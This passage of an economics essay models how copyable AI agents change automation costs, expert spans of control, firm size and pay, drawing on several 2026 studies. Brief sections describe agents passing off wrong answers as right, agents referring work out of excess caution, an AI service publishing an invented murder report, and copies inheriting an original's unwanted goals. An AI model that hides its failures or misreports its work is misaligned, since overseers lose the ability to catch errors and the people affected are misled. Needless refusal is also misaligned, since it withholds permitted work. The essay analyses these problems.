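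Where sharing does work, a few vendors may end up with most of the business, since each new customer lowers the average cost. Brookings warns of natural monopolies, markets that a single supplier can serve most cheaply. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* suggests that standardised work would be the most concentrated. In its simulated job market, inequality between agents was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, on a scale that starts at 0 when all get equal shares and approaches 1 when one takes everything. A monopoly would not necessarily slow automation. A sole vendor could charge $9.90 for a case that costs it $5.50, and the ten firms would still switch. Their staff would lose the work, and the vendor would keep nearly all the savings.

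### Jobs too small to hire for

Many small jobs never get done because finding a worker, agreeing a price and explaining what is wanted can take longer than the job itself. With a general model that is already trained and available, the fixed cost may be the minute it takes to write the request. Since nobody would otherwise do the job, it is worth giving to the model when *F* + *r* + *v* + *e* is less than the job's value.

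A café owner might want to know whether any of her six supplier contracts will renew automatically this spring. The answer is worth about $20 to her, less than it would cost to brief and pay someone to find it. Running an AI agent on such a job costs little. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a cost of $0.22 a case for an agent that processes a company's equipment requests using one of the most capable models. If the agent finds a renewal clause, the owner can check it in a minute, but if it reports that there is none, she can be sure only by reading all six contracts. Small jobs are therefore most worth handing over when a correct answer is easy to confirm or a mistake does little harm.

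Copying makes it possible to do, in bulk, jobs that were not worth paying a person to do. An insurer could have AI copies reread ten years of closed claims for one misapplied clause, although no single file would justify half an hour of a clerk's time. Neither computer-vision study could measure this kind of work, because both start from wages that people already earn, and the 2026 paper explicitly assumes that no new tasks appear. Since nobody was being paid to do the work, automating it displaces no one directly, and its extent is hard to measure because there is no wage bill to compare it with.

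If fixed costs stay high for work that depends on a firm's own rules, firms would first automate the most common and the rarest tasks. Staff would keep mid-volume tasks longest, such as a type of claim that comes up three hundred times a year, which needs a proper set-up but is too rare to justify the cost.

### Whether general models make volume unimportant

Both vision studies assume that each task needs its own engineering project, but a general model may need only instructions and access to a few files. If *F* in the example fell from $300,000 to $3,000, the break-even volume would fall from 50,000 cases to 500, and volume would rule out far less office work. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to carry over between settings better than vision models do, though they thought firms would still have to supply specialised knowledge. A smaller *F* does not make every task worth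 automating. A baker using a general model on a phone has almost no set-up cost but saves little time, because photographing the flour takes about as long as looking at it.

When the set-up is cheap, volume can still determine which kind of system a firm uses. For the equipment requests, Yang and colleagues found that a leading model was right 97.3% of the time, while a small, cheap model using the same general-purpose software was right 75% of the time. They then had another agent adapt the small model's harness (the instructions, tools and control software around it). The small model's accuracy rose to 98.3%, at about 8% of the leading model's running cost. Using the adapted model saves about 20 cents a case, so if the adaptation cost $2,000, it would pay for itself after roughly 10,000 cases. Below that volume, the firm would still automate the task, but with the leading model. The method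 worked better when cases followed a stable routine, so the relevant volume is the number of similar cases.

However, much of a firm's knowledge is in neither a general model nor any instructions. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the simulated records of a fictional company. When every rule needed was in the question or a company document, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. Other questions depended on a fact that was in no document. In one, the sales system showed that a customer was owed no credit for poor service, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent complaint, up to fifteen. The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts at such questions, and four of the six models were right in 6 at most. The researchers made the test hard by choosing questions whose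 obvious answer is wrong, but the evidence was always somewhere in the records, whereas a real promise may exist only in the salesperson's memory.

Agents might eventually do the set-up themselves, which would reduce *F* for every firm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, tested this on a real project in which an engineer had spent four months building a system that turns plain questions into database queries. Fifteen models questioned a simulated customer and recovered 60% of the requirements on average, while the best recovered just over 80%. They left about a fifth of what the customer disclosed out of the final document. When agents went on to build the system, two of eight attempts met all the targets. One system that did well on public tests produced invalid queries for 13 of the customer's 100 real questions. A firm could pay for eight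 attempts and keep one that passes, but only if it knows which requirements to test for, and the agents often failed to find these. The results come from one project, so they are weak evidence about easier ones.

AI developers are spending heavily on people to do this work. In May, OpenAI (2026) launched a company that places engineers inside client firms. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), the company started with $4 billion and had hundreds of these engineers after its second acquisition. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers for similar work by the end of 2027. This spending suggests that fixed costs remain high for the systems large companies want, though not necessarily for smaller ones.

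A firm can also spread the cost of one set-up over several tasks. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Google adapted a model to its own code, which runs to billions of lines and relies on libraries that no outsider uses. The adapted model then helped maintain the code and make data centres more efficient. Similarly, an insurer that has connected its policy records to automate spoiled-food claims has already paid part of the cost of automating motor claims. A task too rare to justify its own system may be worth adding to an existing one, which gives an advantage to firms that have already automated a larger task.

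## The view that people will handle what the copies cannot

A firm's AI system will be unable to handle some cases, however the firm sets it up. An insurer that automates food-spoilage claims will still occasionally get one where the freezer belonged to a tenant, or the power failed the day before the storm. Some economists expect such exceptions to become people's main work, with copies settling the routine cases and a smaller group of experts handling the rest. The theory they use was originally about firms staffed entirely by people.

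### One expert, many workers

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, the economist Luis Garicano (2000) asked how a firm should spread knowledge among its staff when it is costly to match problems with the people who can solve them. Teaching everyone everything would be expensive. In his model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others up to specialists. A specialist can reuse the same knowledge on many problems but has limited time. As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) explain in their survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, workers handle the routine problems so that specialists can spend their time on the harder ones.

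The span of control follows from how often workers need help. Let *z* be the share of problems that a worker solves alone. Let *h* now stand for the time a helper spends on one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. While *n* workers each attempt a problem, they raise *n*(1 − *z*) questions, which take up *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of the helper's time. The helper is fully occupied when this equals 1, so

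*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

If a claim takes a worker an hour and a question takes the helper six minutes, *h* is 0.1. One helper can then serve 50 workers who solve 80% of their claims, or 100 workers who solve 90%. Faster communication has a similar effect, since halving *h* doubles the number of workers a helper can serve. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this to explain why, from the late 1980s, American wages became more unequal among high earners and slightly more equal among low earners. In their account, better communication let the best experts serve more people and made it matter less how much those people knew.

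### When the workers are copies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. Firms can turn compute into any number of identical agents that all solve the same share of problems. An autonomous agent can do anything a person with the same knowledge can, including working alone, working under an expert and answering other people's questions. Firms never use one agent to help another, because the helper could not solve any problem that the other could not. A less capable AI can still work under a more capable one if it needs much less compute.

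The model measures compute in human time, so one agent attempts one problem in the time a person would take. Real agents can be much faster, so cases handled per hour of a helper's time is a more useful measure than copies per helper. If an agent finishes a claim in five minutes and solves 90% of them, a helper who spends six minutes on each of the rest can keep up with only about eight agents. Those eight agents get through about 100 claims an hour, as many as 100 human workers who have the same success rate and take an hour per claim.

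Who gains depends on whether compute or human time is scarcer. Suppose agents solve 80% of problems, an expert can solve 96%, and *h* is still 0.1. The expert serves 50 agents, and together they solve 48 problems in the time the agents alone would solve 40. If there are more agents than experts can serve, some agents have to work alone, so an agent's rent equals what it produces alone. The firm pays 40 for its agents, and competition between firms gives the other 8 to the expert. If compute is scarce and such experts are plentiful, some experts have to work alone, each solving 0.96 problems in that time. Firms then need to pay each expert no more than 0.96, and the owners of the compute collect the remaining gain of about 7.

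Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant, citing two centuries of growth in computing capacity and an estimate that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. The assumption is more plausible for routine office tasks than for Restrepo's brain-sized machines.

Even with abundant compute, a wider span does not mean higher pay. Suppose the agents improve until they solve 90% of problems. The expert now serves 100 of them instead of 50, but earns 6 instead of 8. She still answers ten questions in the same time, and the questions have become harder, so she can solve only six of them where she used to solve eight. In the model, the pay of an expert who helps agents is

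(1/*h*) × (*z*_expert − *z*_AI) / (1 − *z*_AI),

where the second fraction is the chance that the expert succeeds on a problem that has defeated the AI. Only an expert who can solve everything is unaffected by the improvement.

Which way people move depends on whose knowledge the AI matches. Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows about as much as the people who did routine work before it arrived. Such an AI makes routine labour cheap and raises the demand for helpers. The most knowledgeable experts switch to supporting AI agents, and the best routine workers become helpers. People who stay in routine work now compete with agents and get help from less knowledgeable colleagues than before.

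An advanced AI matches the knowledge of people who used to be experts. It makes help cheap, so the least knowledgeable workers take their questions to the AI, and people who barely qualified as experts return to routine work. The same system could count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where people need less knowledge to become experts.

Total pay rises in both cases, but people who know about as much as the AI always lose. The most knowledgeable gain as long as the AI cannot solve everything and helping takes little enough time. The least knowledgeable gain only once the AI is good enough. The paper's evidence for these movements is thin, consisting mainly of a 2022 survey in which merger lawyers reported that AI had freed juniors for harder work, and a study of investment banks where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners.

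These results also assume there is more work than people and agents can do together. An insurer cannot count on that, because the storm determines how many claims arrive. With 10,000 claims, raising the agents' success rate from 80% to 90% cuts the number of questions from 2,000 to 1,000 and the helpers' time from 200 hours to 100. Ide and Talamàs find that if compute outgrows the supply of work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people keep working on the problems it cannot solve.

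The supply of exceptions can also shrink as experts answer questions. A human worker who asks about a tenant's freezer may remember the answer, but when an agent asks, the firm can add the answer to the notes that every copy uses, if the expert can put it into words. An exception that recurs often enough then becomes a routine case. People would keep the problems that are rare, new or hard to explain, and experts would stay busy only if firms had enough of them.

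### AI that can only advise

Some AI systems can answer questions but cannot do the work themselves, because of technical limits or a legal rule. Ide and Talamàs find that such systems help a different group of people. For example, a worker who can settle only 20 claims in 100 on her own might settle 97 with an AI adviser. If the AI could also work alone, its time would have a price, and about 8 of the 97 would go towards paying for it, leaving her with about 89. If it can only advise and compute is abundant, some compute stands idle and its price falls to zero, so she keeps all 97. She also faces no competition from AI for the routine work.

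The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI because it gives them cheap routine labour, whereas an AI that only advises may compete with them to answer questions. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI because all the compute is used. A rule that AI may only advise would therefore make incomes more equal but reduce total output.

The distinction between AI that assists workers and AI that works autonomously may explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. In a customer-support centre, an AI assistant raised the productivity of less skilled staff most and hardly helped experienced staff. But after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, American firms advertised fewer office jobs that needed little knowledge and more executive jobs, as we would expect if they saw AI as an autonomous worker that could do basic tasks. The evidence from job advertisements is weaker because other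 things that affect hiring changed over the same period.

### When people and machines are good at different things

Under the assumptions so far, whoever knows more can solve every problem the other can. Real AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, so Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, give each problem two dimensions, and solving it requires enough knowledge in both. Settling a difficult claim might require finding the right clause in hundreds of pages, where AI is stronger, and judging whether the claimant's account is plausible, where people are stronger.

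Suppose that out of 100 claims, both the AI and a person could settle 10, only the AI could settle 30, only the person could settle 20, and neither could settle 40. The AI goes first and fails on 60 claims, of which the person settles 20, or 33%. Working alone on new claims, the person would settle 30%. The model assumes that a referred claim takes the person as long as a new one, so the person does better only because the AI removes 30 claims that they could not have settled and only 10 that they could. With abundant compute, the person's pay equals their success rate on the claims they receive.

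Suppose the AI gets better at judging claimants' accounts, where it has been weak. It learns to settle 8 of the claims that only a person could settle before, and 24 of those that neither could. The person now receives 28 claims and settles 12, or 43%. Their pay rises by more than a quarter, although the number of claims that need a person has dropped from 20 to 12. If the AI had instead learned to settle 10 of the first group and 18 of the second, the person would settle 10 claims out of 32, and their pay would fall slightly.

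The result changes if people can build on the AI's unfinished work. A person might settle a claim that neither could settle alone by using the clause the AI found and judging the account themselves. Making such hand-overs better raises the value of human help at first. But if the person and the AI can combine their strengths perfectly, they can already settle together any claim the AI would learn to settle by improving on its weak side, so that improvement always lowers pay.

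*The Turing Valley* also shows why a common test of human value can mislead. Researchers often compare how well AI performs alone and with a person. In the first case above, the gap shrinks from 20 claims to 12 even though the person's time becomes more valuable, because less of it is spent on hopeless claims. But if the number of claims stays at 100, the person now receives 28 instead of 60, and so has less than half as much work, at a higher rate of pay.

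### Why an expert may serve fewer people at first

In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) reach the less expected result that the best span of control can shrink before it grows. They measure the span as the number of human workers per expert, leaving out the copies. They also assume that wrong AI output looks just like correct output to anyone without the relevant knowledge, so the firm has people check all AI output.

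In the first of the paper's four arrangements, AI does the easiest tasks and workers check the results. The table uses the paper's formulas and one of its sets of wages and working times, with an AI error rate of 20%. Checking a result takes 40% as long as doing the task, and redoing a failed task takes 80% as long.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Workers per 100 tasks | Experts per 100 tasks | Workers per expert |
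|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 82 | 25 | 3.25 |
| 60% | 74 | 20 | 3.68 |
| 80% | 65 | 10 | 6.48 |

At first, AI reduces the number of workers slightly faster than the number of experts, so each expert helps fewer workers. With fewer workers to pay, the firm can afford more knowledgeable ones, who ask fewer questions. Workers also have to check what the AI does, so they need to know more as it takes on harder tasks. Eventually they need so little help that the number of experts falls quickly. With these numbers, the early drop in workers per expert is small, and the firm needs fewer experts at every stage.

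Demand for experts can rise in the other three arrangements. AI can help workers with problems beyond their own knowledge, answer their questions in place of an expert, or help experts answer faster. In each case the firm can manage with less knowledgeable workers, whom it pays less. At first, these workers create more work for experts, who answer more questions or check more AI-assisted results. As the AI improves, the time it saves experts exceeds the extra work, and each expert can support more workers.

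Xu and colleagues compare their result with two studies of employment. One found that employment of young workers fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. The other found that firms adopting AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, with little change in senior jobs. The pattern fits a shrinking span, but also fits basic autonomous AI in Ide and Talamàs's model equally well. When Xu and colleagues let AI also speed up work that workers already understand, the span can rise from the start, or rise and then fall, instead of dipping first.

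### Failures that nobody notices

The formula for the span assumes that workers refer every problem they can't solve to an expert. People can usually tell when they don't know an answer, but an AI agent may produce a wrong answer that reads like a right one, so the expert never receives the question. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures, lists 152 of its 695 cases as failures that went undetected before they affected later actions or other people. In one, AI at the news service NewsBreak published an invented account of a Christmas Day murder, and local police had to deny it publicly. These cases show that the assumption can fail, though not how often agents miss their own mistakes.

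Let *d* be the share of failures that an agent recognises and passes up. If nobody checks the rest, the span becomes

*n* = 1 / (*h* × *d* × (1 − *z*)).

Missing half the failures therefore doubles the span. A firm that judged its system by how few experts it needed would conclude that the system had improved, although the only change was that it sent out more wrong answers.

Checking the remaining claims reverses the effect. In the next table, the expert spends six minutes on a question, two on a check, and another six on correcting an error. Every check finds any error there is.

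| Claims the agents settle correctly | Claims per expert hour, all failures passed up | Half passed up, no checks | Half passed up, all other claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 100 (10% go out wrong) | 20 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 (5% go out wrong) | 24 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2,000 (0.5% go out wrong) | 29 |

When agents reliably pass their failures to an expert, going from 90% to 99% correct lets one expert cover ten times as many claims. The same improvement adds only five claims an hour if the expert must also check the claims the agents don't pass up. In that case, the expert can never get through more than about 30 an hour, however good the agents become, because each check takes two minutes. Fatigue may lower that limit, which is why *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines a human overseer's span as the number of agents they can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with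 an acceptably low error rate.

Excessive caution also narrows the span. Suppose agents can settle 99% of claims correctly and recognise every claim they can't, but also refer to the expert 5% of the claims they could have settled. The expert then receives about six questions per 100 claims instead of one, and can cover 168 claims an hour instead of 1,000. The span therefore depends as much on how well agents can tell which claims they can settle as on how many they can settle.

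The view that people will handle the exceptions is most convincing where a failure is obvious. An agent has a clear reason to ask for help when code will not run, a bank rejects a payment, or a customer claims for storm damage but the weather records show no storm. An agent that misreads a flood exclusion gets no such signal. Because copies tend to repeat each other's errors, the insurer could settle hundreds of claims wrongly without any copy asking the expert for help.

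## The view that copying changes the size of firms and the value of coordinators

The theory of hierarchies predicts how many agents one expert can serve, but not how many experts and agents belong in the same company. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. An employer with a permanent staff doesn't have to find people and bargain with them every day. A firm grows as long as arranging work inside it costs less than buying it from outside. If AI instances are easier to organise than people, companies could grow much larger. The people who now do the organising could become more valuable or lose their jobs.

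### Copies of the chief executive

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, applies copying to managers as well as engineers in his January 2025 essay on fully automated firms. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so Google has about 30,000 middle managers. An AI with Pichai's judgement could replace them with copies of itself, which would plan every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. Like Hanson, Patel expects firms to copy whole teams that already work well together.

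Merging would bring what the copies learn back to the centre. Pichai learns about Google from reports and meetings that leave out most of the detail. Patel imagines a central model, "mega-Sundar", that sends out copies and then absorbs their knowledge through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Distilling, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, would supply cheap specialists. Patel expects these specialists to have different skills but mostly the same factual knowledge, because facts take up little space in a model.

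In such a firm, hiring means renting more compute, and the expensive jobs are those where more thinking is most valuable. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running its central model, since a single strategic decision can be worth billions. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that exceptional companies don't clone themselves because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. A successful automated company could start again in another industry with the same staff and habits.

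Patel claims that these firms would have no employees with aims of their own. Copying does not guarantee this, since every copy would share any unwanted goal of the original. Patel does expect a conflict of interest between AI managers who know nearly everything about the company and shareholders who know as little as they do now.

Patel expects firms to become much larger but doubts that one will take over the economy. A company's internal plans need the outside test of profits and losses, and a very large company can drift from what its customers want. Firms would also protect their data instead of their staff. General Motors could copy an engineer as good as any at Tesla, but would still lack Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving.

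A chapter co-written by Hitzig (2025) gives a more formal argument for stronger central control. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. AI can turn some of that knowledge into records, and it lets the centre process more of them. For example, an insurer's branch manager may help decide on repairs because only the branch knows which local builders overcharge. Once AI agents have compared enough invoices, head office knows this too and has less reason to leave the decision to the branch.

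### Which limits on firms are human limits

The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding, so something must limit its growth. Economists have since suggested limits such as slow communication, bureaucracy, conflicting interests and skills that are hard to pass on. Hadfield and Koh argue that many of these obstacles come from human traits. People mostly dislike work, know more than they can put into words, and exchange information slowly, while software can send an entire file in an instant.

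Hadfield and Koh describe two ways AI agents might make existing markets more concentrated. The first is scale. Agents produce training data as they work, and a firm can copy an improvement from one agent to all the others, so the firm with the most work may improve fastest and have the lowest costs. The second is scope. Agents may carry skills from one industry to another, making it cheaper to keep unrelated skills in one company. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, this leads to a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few conglomerates. Agents might also speed up research, which could open new markets.

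However, human firms also depend on informal understandings. A colleague who covers for another this week expects the favour back, and both know roughly what a vague instruction means. Developers have mostly trained agents towards narrow targets, such as the number of customers served, and would have to build a substitute for these understandings. Agents may also work better with each other than with people, so a firm that replaced half its staff might coordinate worse than one that replaced everyone or no one.

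### Competence and coordination

Koh returned to the question with Alex Imas and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Their model starts from two differences between people and AI. Scarce experts can charge a premium because, unlike AI, they cannot be copied, and the limits on how well people work together may not apply to AI.

The model separates competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, or skill at working with others. For a firm of *m* workers, human or AI, the paper's worked example uses

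output per worker = *L* × *e*^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

Here *L* is the firm's competence, *y* is the average coordination of its workers, φ is set at 1.75 and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor shrinks as the firm grows, provided *y* is below 1, because each worker has to pay attention to more colleagues. Output per worker peaks when the firm's size is

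*m*_best = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1.

The best firm size is six workers when coordination is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so doubling everyone's skill doubles output without changing the best size. When coordination is above 1, there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues admit that the exact formula is a little "ad hoc", but they prove their main results under more general assumptions.

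### Fourteen people in two firms

The example has fourteen people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. All twelve have coordination of 0.75. The other two are coordinators, who score only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. The product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores,

*L* = 2/(1/coding + 1/writing),

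which stays low if either score is low. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8.

Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 units each. If three of them swap places with three writers from another firm, the average coding and writing scores both become 5, competence rises to 5, and each person produces 13.8 units. At a price of 0.30 a unit, pay per person rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although no one's skills have changed. The twelve specialists produce 165.3 units as two firms of six and 158.9 as one firm of twelve.

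A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70. When one joins each firm, average output per worker falls slightly, to 13.0 units, because the coordinator does little coding or writing. But the firm's total output rises from 82.7 units to 91.0, and the extra 8.3 units are worth about 2.5. Coordinators in these firms earn 2.41 and specialists earn 4.15. A test of individual skill would rank the coordinators last and would not measure what they add to the firm's output. Imas and colleagues argue that most AI benchmarks have the same fault, because they compare one AI with one person.

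### What AI does to pay

The researchers then add an AI system that costs 1 per copy to run. Firms can sell to a very large market or to a small niche, and people who leave these firms can earn 0.25 elsewhere.

| AI available | Task skill | Coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Coordinators in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Average at both | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
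| Very competent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Very good at coordination | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 1 |
| Better than people at both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average AI scores the same as individual people. Its best firms have about seven copies and produce only 4.9 units per copy, far less than the human teams. Pay still falls, because entrants can keep starting such firms until the price of a unit drops from 0.30 to 0.20, an AI firm's cost of making one. Nobody loses their job, but specialists lose 30% of their pay. Coordinators lose 46%, presumably because both coordinators now work in one firm with about five specialists, while the other specialists have joined AI firms.

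When the AI's task skill rises to 12, the price falls below 0.03 and coordinators earn more than specialists. A coordinator does a twelfth as much task work as a copy, which is worth 0.08. Their better coordination also makes the copies around them more productive, which is worth another 0.39. In general, a person who works alongside AI earns the cost of one copy, plus the value of what they do better than the copy, minus the value of what they do worse.

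The model measures these wages against the cost of compute, which makes them look worse than they are. Between the first row and the third, a specialist's pay falls by about nine tenths, but so does the price of what the firms make, so the pay buys about 14 units in both cases. The specialist's buying power falls sharply only for things that have not become cheaper, which might include housing.

Coordinators are worth more than specialists only while the AI is good at tasks and poor at teamwork. When its coordination passes 1, a single AI firm supplies the large market, and about half the coordinators lose their jobs even though the AI's task skill is only average. If the AI is better than people at both tasks and coordination, neither coordinator has a job. All twelve specialists still work, because the niche is too small for a giant firm to use its advantage and the specialists accept low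 enough pay. The last row describes AI that has only just passed people, and the researchers do not consider how further improvement would affect jobs.

A firm can lose all its people before AI coordinates as well as they do. In another of the paper's examples, AI does every task twice as well as people, people have a coordination level of 0.95, and they can earn 0.6 times the cost of an AI copy by working elsewhere. The paper's formula implies that the last people leave the firm when AI's coordination level reaches about 0.88. People still coordinate better at that point, but not by enough to make up for their weaker task work.

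A coordinator's pay can also rise before it falls. As AI improves and firms grow, coordination becomes more valuable because it affects more colleagues. In one of the paper's examples, a coordinator's wage follows this pattern, but it would have fallen throughout if the firms had not changed.

In a note announcing the work, Imas says that AI is likely to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. Early evidence does not clearly show that order. Xu and colleagues discuss a fall in junior employment, and Imas and colleagues cite a 4.2% drop in starting wages. In the model, pay adjusts freely, but a real employer may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages.

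### Why copies can lose to a mixed team

A coder and a writer make up for each other's weaknesses, but copies of an AI all have the same weaknesses, so a thousand copies have the same average scores as one. Copying a model that scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing gives a large firm with a competence of 1.8, no better than a firm of coders. Imas and colleagues call the combined ability of different workers "mosaic intelligence". It explains how people who each score below an AI can produce more than its copies when they work together.

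The team tested the idea for a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). A Chinese account, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), reports that 100 people took tests in six areas, including mathematics, science and culture. A person's score in one area barely predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. These results support the claim that people's skills are uneven in different ways, although coordinating a pair for a test is much easier than coordinating a company.

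The human advantage also depends on the paper's assumption that there is only one type of AI. Suppose firms could rent a coding model that scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writing model with the reverse scores, both with coordination of 0.78. By the paper's formulas, a balanced group of the two would produce about 14.7 units per copy, more than the human specialists' 13.8, and a human specialist could earn at most about 0.94. Patel's distilled specialists would be such models. Giving copies of one model different instructions might help a little, but they would still share the weaknesses in their weights. Mixed human teams are therefore safest where every available model is weak at the same things.

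### Gradual and sudden displacement

People can lose work in two ways as AI improves. A firm that employs both people and AI may gradually reduce the human share, or AI-only firms may undercut all-human firms and put them out of business. Imas and colleagues show both by raising what people can earn elsewhere to 1, the cost of a copy. The coordinators stay out of work throughout.

On the gradual path, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. One mixed firm in the niche market employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists at the start, 2.4 when skill reaches 3.15, and none by about 3.30. The path begins after AI has replaced the all-human firms in that market, so it leaves out the earlier losses.

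On the sudden path, task skill stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when a firm of about eleven copies can make a unit as cheaply as a balanced team of six people. Any further improvement in coordination puts all twelve out of work. Wages fall from 1.14 to 1 before this happens, so they would give a warning that employment figures would not.

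An industry's path depends on whether people and AI are more productive in the same firm. If people are better at one task, AI is better at another, and they coordinate equally well, firms employ both because each makes up for the other's weakness. As the AI gets better at its weak task, firms need fewer people. But if people and AI have the same task skills and people coordinate much better, adding copies to a human team makes the team less effective, so people and copies work in separate firms. A small change in costs can then decide which firms survive.

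The jump is sharp partly because every human team in the example has the same costs. In a real industry, some firms have lower costs than others, and contracts and loyal customers would delay the switch. The industry would probably lose its human firms over some years, starting with the most expensive. Even so, headcount in the surviving firms could show no decline while the industry as a whole lost workers.

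### One giant firm or many small ones

Imas and colleagues prove that if AI coordination exceeds 1, a large enough market ends up with nearly all its output coming from firms about as large as the market itself. If it is below 1, a growing market adds more firms of limited size. Once AI coordinates better than people, a firm that grows has reason to replace people with AI, which raises its average coordination and can make further growth worthwhile. If coordination keeps improving after a giant firm appears, the firm's workforce eventually shrinks, because fewer copies can make everything that customers will buy.

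The researchers repeatedly describe these outcomes as consequences of the model's assumptions, not forecasts. They expect that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single giant firm. The model also assumes that the price of compute stays the same however many copies a firm runs, but a firm that tried to supply a whole economy might push the price up.

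In early measurements, the coordination of current agents is well below 1. Under the model, firms may therefore get smaller at first, as each person accomplishes more with AI. This fits a study the paper cites, in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than similar young companies. The study is weak evidence for the model, since any labour-saving technology could have the same effect.

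*The Headless Firm* predicts the opposite in the long run. In industries where knowledge changes quickly, it predicts that large companies will give way to very small specialised units and thin layers that direct work between them. The reason is that a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests and results, reduces the number of links needed. In older software systems built from separate parts, linking every part to every other means that the number of links grows with the square of the number of parts. With a shared protocol, each part needs only one link, so twenty suppliers would need 20 links instead of 190.

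Both predictions are consistent with Coase, because AI could lower the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from outside. The result depends on which cost falls further. An insurer can easily buy a weather check from another company, since the question is short and the answer is easy to confirm. It has more reason to handle complaints itself, because a good answer may depend on years of correspondence that it cannot freely share. AI could therefore make a company smaller in one kind of work and larger in another.

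*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a less dramatic route to automated companies. Firms begin by reorganising work into steps that specialised systems can do, rather than by copying whole workers. They then automate the management of those steps, while boards of directors remain human. Large conglomerates have an advantage because they hold the most data on which management practices succeed, but regulators break many of them up, more readily than in the past because splitting an automated company wastes less. Copying makes this plausible, since both halves of a divided company could keep copies of the same trained workers.

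### Who owns a copy and who gets paid

The size of a firm also depends on whether a copy counts as part of it. A human worker who takes a job usually has the skill, owes the work, does it and receives the pay. With copied agents, these roles can be split among different parties. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) sets out three rules for the same act of copying.

| Rule | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who gets paid |
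|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed capacity | The original owner | A temporary worker with no account | The original owner |
| Successor | The copy | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

Under the third rule, a copy inherits the original's standing commitments but not its money. When any member of the group completes a task, the duty to do it ends for all of them.

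The researchers tested the rules in a simulation in which sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning skill served eight customers. The customers posted 64 route-planning tasks, of which at most four could run at once. Every rule produced the same routes at the same times. But the new-supplier and successor rules each produced 40 economic participants, while the licensing rule produced 24, plus 64 temporary workers that each disappeared after one task. Counting firms would therefore show a larger industry under the first two rules, even though the work was the same.

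Who benefits from copying also depends on the choice of rule. Hanson's contract lawyer and her copies follow the first rule, since each copy earns its own wage. Firms that rent AI today use something closer to the second, in which the developer collects the fee. If an insurer could license its trained claims agent to rivals, it would earn money from every copy without hiring anyone.

The simulation does not show which rule works best, because every task succeeded and no one had to pay for a failure. Under the licensing rule, a temporary worker that owes the task but has no account cannot compensate a customer for a mistake. Hadfield and Koh discuss two remedies. The law could require a registered person or company to answer for each agent, though courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Or the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it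 does companies, but each agent would then need assets that a court could seize. An owner or customer who has to pay for a copy's mistakes has a reason to have the work checked first.

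## The view that checking becomes the scarce input

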